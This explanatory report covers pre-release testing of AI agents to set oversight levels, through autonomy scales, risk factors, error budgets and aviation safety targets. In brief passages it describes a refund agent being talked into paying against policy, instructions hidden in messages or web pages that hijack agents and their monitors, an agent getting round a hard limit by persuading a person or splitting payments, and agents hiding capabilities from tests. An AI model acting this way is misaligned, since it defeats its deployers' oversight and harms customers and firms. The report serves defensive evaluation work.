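# Testing AI agents before release to decide how much human oversight they need

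## What is decided before an AI agent is released

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and run office workflows. Before releasing an agent, its deployer (the organisation that puts it to work) must decide what it may do alone, what a person must approve, and what it may not do at all. Tests before release provide part of the evidence for that decision. The rest comes from knowing where the agent will be used, especially how much harm a mistake would do there and whether anyone could undo it.

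An online retailer might want an agent to handle complaints. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy and refunds the customer's card. The retailer first has to choose the agent's tools. The agent must be able to read orders and start refunds, but it may not need to edit customer records or send email to any address. The retailer then decides which actions need approval. For example, an employee might have to approve any refund above $100. The retailer must also name someone to monitor the agent's work and decide what that person sees and how soon. Finally, it needs a way to stop the agent. An employee could cut off the agent's access to the payment system, or software could do so when an hour's refunds exceed a set total.

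If a person must approve every refund, the retailer is paying a lot for an agent that only fills in forms, but if no refund needs approval, the agent can repeat one misreading of the policy thousands of times before anyone notices.

### The agent is more than the model

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and runs it in a loop so that it can act. In the retailer's case, the scaffold passes the customer's message to the model, the model outputs a request to look up the order, and the scaffold runs the lookup and returns the result. This process repeats until the case closes. Permissions set what each tool can do, such as whether it can change a database or only read it. Tools and permissions together determine the agent's action space, the set of actions it can take. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework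 for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government authority for organisations that deploy agents, also lists access controls, human approvals and logging among an agent's usual components.

Testing only the model misses faults in the rest of the system. When Google and several Singapore agencies tried out an agent that operates a computer through its screen, the agent had difficulty reproducing long chatbot replies accurately because it read them from screenshots. A question-and-answer test of the model would probably not have revealed this problem. In another of IMDA's cases, the AI consultancy Knovel Engineering tested a property company's internal agent by logging in as users with restricted access and asking indirect questions about data those users were not allowed to see, such as one hotel's quarterly revenue. Whether the agent reveals that figure depends on how the user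 accounts, the database and the model are connected.

Long tasks are another reason to test an agent as a whole. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that errors that are rare in single actions compound over a long sequence. If a refund takes six steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole refund succeeds only about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). They describe a company that built an agent to troubleshoot cloud computing services and tested its information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Good scores on each skill don't show whether the agent will combine them properly, and Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than running the agent from end to end in conditions close to real use. IMDA now recommends much the same, and adds that agents that work together should also be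 tested together. One of its examples of conflict is a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the large ones.

### Capability, reliability and propensity

Three properties of an agent matter for the decision, and a single score can hide the differences between them. Capability is what the agent can do when it tries and conditions are favourable. Reliability is how dependably it performs across repeated runs, changed conditions and new cases. Propensity is how likely it is to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise.

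Suppose the retailer's testers give the agent an awkward order with two parcels, one broken item, and a discount spread over the whole basket. The agent sometimes calculates the refund to the cent, so it has the capability. But it gets the sum right in only fifteen of twenty runs of the same case, which is poor reliability for an agent that handles money. The developers fix this, and the agent now scores twenty out of twenty. Then a tester plays an angry customer who invents a promise made over the phone, and the agent pays, although it can state the rule that forbids the payment. This is a fault of propensity, which more arithmetic tests would not have exposed. Another agent could have the opposite problem, never bending the policy but regularly mixing up order numbers.

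The contrast between capability and propensity is central to work on much larger dangers. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wanted developers to test both whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities are enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Under this rule, capability determines the worst case, and a developer needs very strong evidence about propensity before deploying such a model.

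Shevlane and colleagues excluded incompetence from their scheme because they considered existing tests of accuracy and robustness best suited to it. Incompetence is likely to be most of the problem with a refund agent, so its deployer cannot adopt their scheme unchanged. An average success rate is also not enough to decide how much oversight an agent needs. Shavit and colleagues warned that agents may succeed on average while being unreliable in rare but important cases, which firms in a hurry may miss or ignore.

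### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on demand | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
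| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works over long stretches, and asks for advice | The user gives feedback, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | The user approves, rejects or supplies missing credentials |
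| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The refund agent consults an employee at both level 3 and level 4. At level 3 it might ask how to treat a loyal customer whose claim came in late, while at level 4 it would decide the refund amount itself and wait for the employee to approve or reject it.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer can build an agent at any of the five levels. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while a less capable one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from the reach of the agent's tools. An agent that can call only a calculator might still run all day unsupervised. IMDA similarly separates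 autonomy from action space, though it also calls action space "capabilities", which could cause confusion. The retailer can therefore reduce its risk either by taking tools away from the agent or by involving people more.

Deployers seem free to choose an agent's autonomy level whatever the tests show, but the results still narrow the range of sensible choices. For example, it would be foolish to run an agent at level 5, where it works alone, if it botches one refund in ten. In the test that Feng and colleagues sketch, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers class it at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The test finds the least help with which the agent succeeds, so the result works better as an upper limit on autonomy than as a description of how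 the agent actually runs. It also doesn't account for how serious the remaining failures are.

An agent's autonomy level does not measure its safety either. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that needs approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it on its own, if the user can simply grant the approval. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the refund case that is the customer, who would gladly approve every payment, so the retailer has to make an employee the approver.

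### Approval, monitoring, review and hard limits

IMDA recommends requiring human approval before an agent does anything high-stakes, irreversible (such as a payment or deletion), or out of the ordinary. Approval can prevent harm altogether if the reviewer spots the mistake. Reviewers need context to do that, which is why the Chinese company Tencent has its coding agent explain complex commands in plain language when it asks permission to run them. They also need time, and Shavit and colleagues note that people who must approve many decisions can give little thought to each. If no reviewer is available, IMDA advises denying the action by default.

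In monitoring, a person or a second AI system follows the agent's actions as it works and can interrupt it, for example when it sends a fifth refund to the same card. An agent can finish doing damage before a person reacts. An AI monitor can keep pace, but Shavit and colleagues observe that malicious text that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads it.

In review, people check a log of what the agent did after it has acted. This doesn't slow the agent down, and people can see far more of its work than they could if they had to approve each action. But review comes too late to prevent the mistakes it finds, so Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions checked only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Store credit is fairly easy to reverse because the retailer can cancel it, but money sent to a stranger's card is hard to recover.

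A hard limit blocks an action whatever the model outputs, so no human has to judge the action when the agent attempts it. For example, a payment system can reject every refund above $200. Instructing the agent never to refund more than $200 is much weaker, since the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may persuade the model to break it. IMDA therefore prefers access controls to prompts wherever a fixed rule can express the risk. But an agent may still find a way around a hard limit. Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent without permission for some action could email a person and persuade them to take it. The refund agent could more simply make two payments of $150 on one order, unless the retailer also caps the total per order.

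How to stop an agent also needs some thought. Shavit and colleagues distinguish revoking one kind of access, such as financial credentials, from shutting down the whole agent, and they warn about agents that stop halfway through a task. If the refund agent stops after paying but before marking the order as refunded, the next person to open the case may pay again.

The automation firm Dayos combined several of these forms in a case that IMDA describes. It built an agent to handle internal IT requests and sorted the requests into three tiers. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos assigned the tiers by asking how bad an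 error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. These criteria all concern the action, so testing has to measure how often this particular agent gets it wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were asking how much control to give a machine long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and treated the operator's control as varying with the degree of automation. Researchers of the time spoke of supervisory control, in which a computer runs a device for short periods under restricted conditions while a person watches from a distance and occasionally steers or reprograms it. In one experimental system, the operator programmed a mechanical arm, command by command, to take a nut off a bolt, and could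 regain control at once by pulling a stick.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions to automate and to what extent. They stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An employee who approves an agent's refunds does a different job from the clerk who used to decide them, and may be worse at it. The numbered levels of driving automation apply similar thinking to cars. A level 3 car, which Shavit and colleagues use as an example, can drive without human intervention only under certain circumstances.

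The operator of that mechanical arm knew what its program contained, but nobody writes out a language-model agent's behaviour in advance, so its deployer has to test it to learn how it behaves. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues proposed that test results should inform whether a developer deploys a model and with what safeguards, and that the developer should gradually widen the model's exposure to the world as evidence of its safety builds up. Shavit and colleagues gathered most of the measures described above into one set of practices for agents. One question they left open was how the need for human approval should depend on an agent's measured reliability at the task.

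Deciding how much human oversight an AI agent needs usually begins with describing the agent and its setting, sometimes in an agentic profile that rates the agent on a few standard dimensions. The deployer then decides how much assurance, or confidence justified by evidence, the intended use requires. Testers measure the agent's capability, reliability and propensity, and work out what their results can prove. On that basis, the deployer chooses the oversight, checks that the overseers catch mistakes, and tests again whenever the agent or its setting changes.

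## Describing the agent and the setting it will work in

Before testing an agent, its deployer writes down how it works, what it can access and who it will deal with. Testers need this description because the same language model needs different tests for different jobs. For example, if an agent can only read documents, testers do not need to check whether it pays the wrong customer.

The description should record separately what the agent's design makes possible, what its permissions allow and what it usually does, because these can differ. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a taxonomy of agent governance, compares an agent with such differences to an office employee who has full administrator access but by policy carries out only a few everyday tasks. For example, if the retailer's refund agent runs on an account that can also edit customer records, the description should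 include this permission even if the agent's instructions never mention it, so that a tester knows to try to make the agent edit a record.

### Whether the task needs an agent

Some tasks don't need an agent. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on software requirements, proposes that a team explain in writing why a simpler design is not enough and set a measurable threshold at which the added complexity is worthwhile. Some conditions rule out an agent however many reasons favour one, for example when a fixed workflow already does the job, nobody can verify the outcomes, or the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. A team that rejects the agent keeps its written reasons so that later developers know why the system is simple.

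Read literally, this rule would exclude the refund agent, because its payments are hard to reverse. IMDA also thinks fixed workflows suit some tasks better, but it accepts agents that make payments if a person approves the significant ones. The stricter rule seems too restrictive for a $20 refund, since a retailer can absorb a few mistakes of that size. It makes more sense for a $200,000 supplier invoice.

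### Four scales for describing an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The four ratings form the agent's agentic profile. The levels given here come from the 2025 preprint; *Nature* published a later version in August 2026. In the table, the principal is the person or group that directs the agent.

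| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one specific task |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence | Masters a set of closely related tasks |
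| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals | Works across domains that need different skills |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Handles most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | Handles all human cognitive tasks |

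The autonomy scale adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. Like the five user roles described earlier, it depends on how much a person still has to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise against full autonomy unless the agent's effects are fully contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

Efficacy is the agent's power to perceive and change its surroundings. To rate it, an assessor makes two judgements. The first is how much the agent can change. A constrained agent has few actions or only small, local effects, an intermediate one makes substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one comes close to controlling its whole environment. The second concerns the environment. In a simulated environment, testers can often reset whatever the agent does. In a mediated one, the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output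 or act on it. In a physical one, it acts directly on tangible things. The matrix combines the two judgements:

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If an agent can do more than observe, each step down or to the right in the matrix adds one level. This is the same as scoring impact from 1 to 3 and environment from 0 to 2, then adding the scores. So complete control of a simulation (3 + 0) gets the same rating as constrained action in the physical world (1 + 2), which is hard to defend if the rating is meant to track risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. They suggest that adding speed, scale and reversibility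 could improve the matrix.

They also mention empowerment, a possible numerical measure of impact that captures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would separate constrained from intermediate impact at 0.33, and intermediate from comprehensive impact at 0.67. But a refund agent that pays the wrong card may never receive a sign of the mistake, so this measure could miss some of its most costly errors.

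The worked examples show that a profile depends little on skill. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets only E.1 because its moves change nothing outside the game, while a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4.

Goal complexity affects testing most directly. If an agent only summarises documents, testers can compare its summaries with human-written ones. When an agent has to balance several aims over a long task, people may struggle to judge even the finished result, so testers first have to work out what counts as success.

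### Singapore's risk factors

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales leave out several things a deployer needs to know, such as whether the agent handles personal data. IMDA's framework covers more of them. The digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and said that guidelines for testing agents were also in preparation. Version 1.5, released in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, added system complexity and the use of third-party products to the risk factors.

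IMDA treats risk as a function of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Severity depends first on how much error the use can tolerate. Summarising internal meetings, for example, tolerates more mistakes than executing financial transactions. Access to sensitive data raises severity, especially if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. A wide scope of action also raises it, since an agent that can write to a database, rather than only read from it, can damage it. IMDA also considers whether the agent's actions are easy to reverse. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to a customer.

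IMDA lists the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task, measured by the number of steps and the analysis each one needs, as factors that affect the likelihood of harm. System complexity also matters, because agents that hand work to each other can behave in ways that no single agent would. If an outside company supplies or runs the agent, the deployer may know little about how it works.

Access to external systems affects both the severity and the likelihood of a failure. It affects severity because an agent that sends data to an outside service may leak the data or overload the service. It makes failure more likely because an agent that reads outside material may pick up instructions that an attacker has hidden there.

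The framework gives no scores or weights, so each organisation has to build its own scheme. For example, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, using factors such as permissions, data access and human oversight. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, and those at the middle levels get an impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the company's system architects, with testing where appropriate.

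### One model in two settings

Suppose the retailer builds two agents on the same model. The first is a research assistant that reads order records, supplier documents and public web pages, and writes reports for managers on why parcels arrive broken. It can't change any records. The second is the refund agent, which pays refunds of up to $100 on its own and asks an employee to approve anything larger.

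| Entry | Research assistant | Refund agent | Tests that the change calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.2: an employee starts and checks each report | A.3 or A.4: pays small refunds alone | Does it always ask for approval above $100, even if the customer splits the claim? |
| Efficacy | E.2: influences managers | E.3 or E.4: moves money | Does it pay the right card the right amount, and only once? |
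| Goal complexity | GC.3: splits an open question into parts | GC.2: follows one sequence to a refund | Does the whole sequence work, from complaint to closed case? |
| Generality | G.3: searches, analyses and writes | G.2: handles related refund tasks | Does it refuse unrelated requests, such as one for another customer's address? |
| Scope of actions | Reads only | Reads and writes | Do the access controls block changes it has no permission to make? |
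| Reversibility | Staff can correct a report before acting on it | Staff may be unable to recover a payment | What happens if the payment system fails halfway? |
| External systems | Public web pages | Customers' messages and a payment company | Can text hidden in a message or photo redirect a refund? |
| Third parties | Model supplier | Model supplier and payment company | Does it notice when the payment company returns an error? |
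| System complexity | One agent | One agent linked to payment software | Do the agent's records still match the payment software's after an error? |

The assistant is read-only, but its efficacy rating is above E.0, the level for agents that only observe, because its reports influence people's decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, which could not act online, at E.2 for the same reason. If the assistant invents a breakage rate, a manager may drop a good supplier. Its testers should therefore check its figures against the records, and plant misleading instructions on a web page to see whether it follows them. Bank of Singapore has a real agent of this kind, which drafts memos on the sources of customers' wealth from their financial documents. People validate the memos and make the decisions.

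The refund agent is harder to place because a card payment doesn't fit any row of the matrix well. The agent makes small refunds to the customer's card without going through a person, so its environment isn't really mediated, but it doesn't handle a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3, noting that it works mostly through people but can act more directly through other software. The retailer would do better to treat payments as physical actions, since they persist and nobody can simply reset them. That makes the refund agent E.3 if its impact is constrained and E.4 if its impact is intermediate.

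The refund agent can do more direct harm than the assistant, but its goal complexity and generality are lower. A deployer shouldn't add the ratings together, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't propose doing so. The scales are ordinal, so level 4 is higher than level 3 by an unspecified amount, and there is no way to convert a step in generality into a step in efficacy. On the lower readings, both profiles would add up to 10 (2 + 2 + 3 + 3 and 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) despite these differences between the agents.

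A deployer can also change the entries by redesigning the agent. In one of IMDA's cases, the company Terminal 3 runs a payroll agent that never receives salary figures or bank details. Protected hardware holds them and gives the agent only reference codes. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. With this design, the agent has no payroll data to reveal, so the tests should concentrate on whether the hardware withholds the data and enforces the cap.

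### When the other side also uses an agent

The refund agent's description assumes that customers write their own complaints. Some may soon have an AI assistant write them, which would connect the retailer's agent to one that the retailer neither built nor controls. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that deployers can misclassify their systems in this way.

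They distinguish three settings by the rules the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In an open environment, no common authority binds the agents. The agent of a trusted customer who has agreed to the retailer's terms might fall under federated governance, but an anonymous visitor's agent operates in an open environment. The description should therefore name the kinds of outside agent the retailer expects and the rules, if any, that bind them.

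The description also needs to cover what the two sides mean by the same words. A courier's agent might report a parcel as "delivered" when the driver has left it with a neighbour, while the refund agent takes the word to mean that the customer has it. A shared data format doesn't prevent this, because each side can still read the same field differently.

Mistakes also become harder to undo once another organisation has acted on them. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its employer cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the employer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Testers can look for this fault by lowering the limit halfway through a simulated negotiation.

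Simulating the other side's agent is difficult because the deployer can't inspect that agent's model, instructions or logs. Reid and colleagues prefer joint tests in a shared environment. If these aren't possible, the deployer can build a range of plausible counterparts, perhaps including copies of its own agent, but the results depend on how closely they resemble the real ones. Copies are a particularly weak substitute because they probably share the original's blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

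An outside agent's good behaviour during a test is also weak evidence that it is safe to deal with. A single example can prove that an agent has a hidden capability, but no practical number of tests can rule one out, especially if the agent has an incentive to hide it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise treating every outside agent in open environments as a possible adversary. Attacks are already common in some places. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

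A deployer can avoid some of this uncertainty by restricting its agent's contact with other agents. MSD, for instance, confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform by default. The retailer could accept refund claims only through a fixed form, so that a customer's agent has fewer ways to influence the retailer's.

### How far to rely on the description

Careful assessors could disagree about the profile of even a simple agent like the refund agent. One might choose A.3 because an employee decides the large refunds, and another might choose A.4 because the agent handles every small one alone. The definitions can also change as other researchers adopt them. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses the same four dimensions but describes efficacy as the ability to interact directly with the environment, so the research assistant's influence on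 managers might not count as efficacy.

Some researchers try to replace judgement with measurement. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex task that an agent can complete from start to finish above a chosen success rate. This is useful, but it measures capability and reliability rather than how much freedom the deployer gives the agent. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes using the model's internal representations to measure how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Such measurements might reveal more about propensity than a profile does, but they would not show whether the agent has access to a payment account.

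A profile also doesn't measure how well the agent does its job. Two refund agents could have identical ratings even if one makes a mistake once in every ten refunds and the other once in every thousand. The efficacy matrix doesn't include the number of users either, so a research assistant with one reader gets the same rating as one with a million, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that wide deployment greatly increases an agent's effects.

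The autonomy rating is also provisional while the deployer is still choosing the oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend stronger oversight for more autonomous agents, but their scale defines autonomy partly by how much oversight the agent has. If the retailer rates its agent A.4 and the agent fails its tests, the retailer can add approvals and release it at A.2.

Descriptions work best for agents with narrow jobs. Reid and colleagues point out that conventional risk assessment calls for a full list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. They add that many such agents never get beyond experiments because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent until they can list its activities. The retailer can list nearly everything its refund agent may do, but it could not do the same for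 an assistant with free use of an employee's computer.

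## How much assurance different deployments require

After listing what its agent may do, a deployer has to decide how many mistakes of each kind it can accept. These limits have to be specific enough to test. For a refund agent, "sends money to the wrong card at most once a month" can be tested, while "must be reliable" is too vague.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the claim holds, and evidence. Defining failure takes some thought. If the refund agent can't tell whether a claim is valid and passes it to an employee, Pan and colleagues would count that as a success. The retailer might agree but still limit how often the agent does this, because each case takes an employee's time.

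### Working out an error budget

An error budget is the number of errors of a given severity that a deployer will accept in a given period. Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day and makes a severe error, such as paying a large sum to a stranger, once in every 10,000 actions, or about once a day. If the errors are independent, roughly 37% of days will have no severe errors and 26% will have two or more.

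The calculation also has to allow for errors that someone catches in time:

harmful errors per day = *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Here *n* is the number of actions a day, *p* is the chance that an action contains a severe error, and *c* is the share of those errors that a person or a piece of software stops before they do harm. To find the highest error rate the deployer can accept, it sets a budget of *B* harmful errors a day and rearranges the formula:

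highest acceptable *p* = *B* / (*n* × (1 − *c*))

If the retailer will accept one harmful error a month, *B* is about 1/30. If nobody catches errors, the agent can make at most one severe error per 300,000 actions. If employees catch 90% of severe errors in time, the limit rises to one per 30,000.

The agent's actual severe-error rate of 1 in 10,000 is thirty times too high for this budget if nobody catches its errors. The retailer could improve the agent until it reaches 1 in 300,000, but would then need a very large number of test cases to confirm that rate. It could give the agent only 333 actions a day and leave the rest to employees. It could have people check the agent's work, but they would have to catch 29 of every 30 severe errors. Or it could make the errors less severe, for example by paying in store credit or capping each refund at $50. A cap is often the cheapest option because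 it works from the first day.

Reversibility affects how long the retailer has to catch an error. An employee who reads the log every evening could stop most wrong store credits but almost no wrong card payments, so the retailer should estimate *c* separately for each.

The retailer should also set a separate budget for each grade of severity. It might accept fifty refunds a day that are off by a few dollars, but only one a month that sends a large sum to the wrong person. It may not want to set any acceptable rate for leaks of its whole customer database, and would do better to deny the agent access to the database. A single budget in dollars would hide these differences, because a year of small savings could seem to offset one leak.

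Averages can also hide clusters of errors. An agent that makes one severe error every day has the same yearly rate as an agent that misreads a new policy and makes 365 severe errors in one afternoon. Pan and colleagues warn that failures in real records often cluster like this. A daily or monthly budget therefore needs a second limit on how much damage the agent can do before something stops it, such as the hourly refund total that cuts off its access to the payment system.

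The number of actions an agent takes matters as much as its skill. In a small shop where the same agent takes 100 actions a day, a severe error would occur about once every 100 days. The owner might reasonably let it work alone even if its test results would be unacceptable at the large retailer. For the same reason, a count of incidents is hard to interpret by itself. Pan and colleagues note that incident reports seldom record exposure, such as the number of tasks or tool calls, which is needed to turn a count into a rate.

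### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

For decades, aircraft engineers have required more evidence of safety where a failure would cause more harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, grades failures by severity and gives an allowable probability for each grade.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
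| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Failures that don't affect safety have no probability target, and manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures. From "minor" upwards, each step in severity makes the target a hundred times stricter.

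The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, comes from an error budget. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divides the budget equally among them (10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would then experience each of these failures about once every 333 years.

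The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, except in a few cases where the failure is physically implausible or could cause one only in extremely rare conditions. The FAA treats its numbers as guidelines, and meeting them provides only part of the evidence. Engineers can't test every state of a complex, highly connected system, so for these systems the FAA also looks at how carefully the manufacturer set and checked requirements and verified the design. It expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

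The FAA requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability for evacuation equipment, instead of applying its usual probability targets. Emergency evacuations vary so much that it could not define suitable scenarios for testing the equipment against those targets. A deployer that can't estimate how often an agent will meet a clever fraudster could similarly require a payment cap, whatever the agent's test scores.

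Factories and chemical plants often use a different scheme. IEC 61508, a standard from an international body for electrical technology (IEC, 1997), defines four safety integrity levels. Each level applies to a safety function, such as a system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high, rather than to the whole plant. The standard has one scale for functions that rarely have to act, roughly once a year or less, and another for functions that act often or continuously.

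| Safety integrity level | Rarely used: chance of failing when needed | Often used: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The figures for level 4 differ by a factor of 10,000 because their units differ. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is about 10⁻⁵ per year.

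A later part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several ways to derive the level from the risk. In the simplest calculation, engineers compare the harm they expect without the safety function with the harm they can tolerate. Suppose a company expects its invoice agent to attempt a ruinous transfer about once a year, and will tolerate one such transfer in 500 years. It needs a cap that fails on fewer than 1 in 500 attempts, a probability of 0.002, which falls in level 2. Testers can probably show this for a simple cap much more easily than they could show that the agent almost never attempts the transfer. The calculation would be too optimistic if an attacker were steering the agent, because the attacker would look for cases in which the cap fails.

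The IEC's conditions for combining safeguards apply directly to human approval. Before engineers treat two safeguards as independent, the IEC wants them to work by entirely different methods and to share no part or service whose failure could disable both. An employee who approves refunds by reading the agent's own summary doesn't meet this standard. Suppose an agent makes a severe error once in 1,000 actions and its reviewers miss one error in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives one harmful error in 10,000 actions, which is correct only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the agent's. If the reviewers struggle with the same confusing claims as the agent and miss half of its errors, the rate is one in 2,000.

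Under the IEC's rules, no one may claim a failure rate below the bottom of level 4 for a single system. The IEC also accepted that engineers can calculate reliability only for hardware, where parts fail at random. For faults built into a design, they need judgement and careful working methods. An agent's misreading of a policy is much more like a design fault than a worn part, so a deployer should be suspicious of any calculation that gives an agent a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

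### What five fields require

AI agents in general have no equivalent of the aviation table. Requirements depend on the field and sometimes on the exact use. The EU AI Act, which appears in this table, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and its duties for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet.

| Field | Who decides | Evidence the rules demand | Human role fixed by rule | Numerical threshold |
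|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A regulator or approved assessor, if the AI counts as a medical device | Evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended | In most places, a licensed professional must prescribe | No general one |
| Road vehicles | EU: an approval authority. US: the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | EU: safety documents and tests. US: compliance with federal standards | At level 3, a driver ready to take over | EU rules of 2022 suggest 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, but allow other measures |
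| Finance | The firm, under a supervisor | EU: the AI Act's duties for credit scoring, from December 2027 | EU: people must be able to oversee credit scoring, from the same date | None for accuracy |
| Software operations | The company | None specific to agents, outside critical infrastructure | None | None |
| Government services | The authority that uses the system | EU: an assessment of effects on people's rights for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | EU: two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions | None |

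Road vehicles come closest to the aviation approach, probably because people can count crashes and miles or hours driven. Pan and colleagues use mileage as the measure of exposure in their study of autonomous vehicles. But the European figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may argue for safety in another way.

Rules in medicine have traditionally limited who may make a decision as well as which devices a company may sell. Those limits are starting to change. In a Utah pilot, for example, an AI issues new acne prescriptions, and physicians review fewer of them as the pilot proceeds.

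Under the AI Act, a system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that detects financial fraud is not. Wrongly freezing someone's bank account on suspicion of fraud could hurt them as much as wrongly refusing them a loan, so a bank shouldn't treat the legal category as a measure of harm. Financial rules can require hard limits instead of human approval. Since 2010, a US securities rule has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders above limits that each firm sets in advance.

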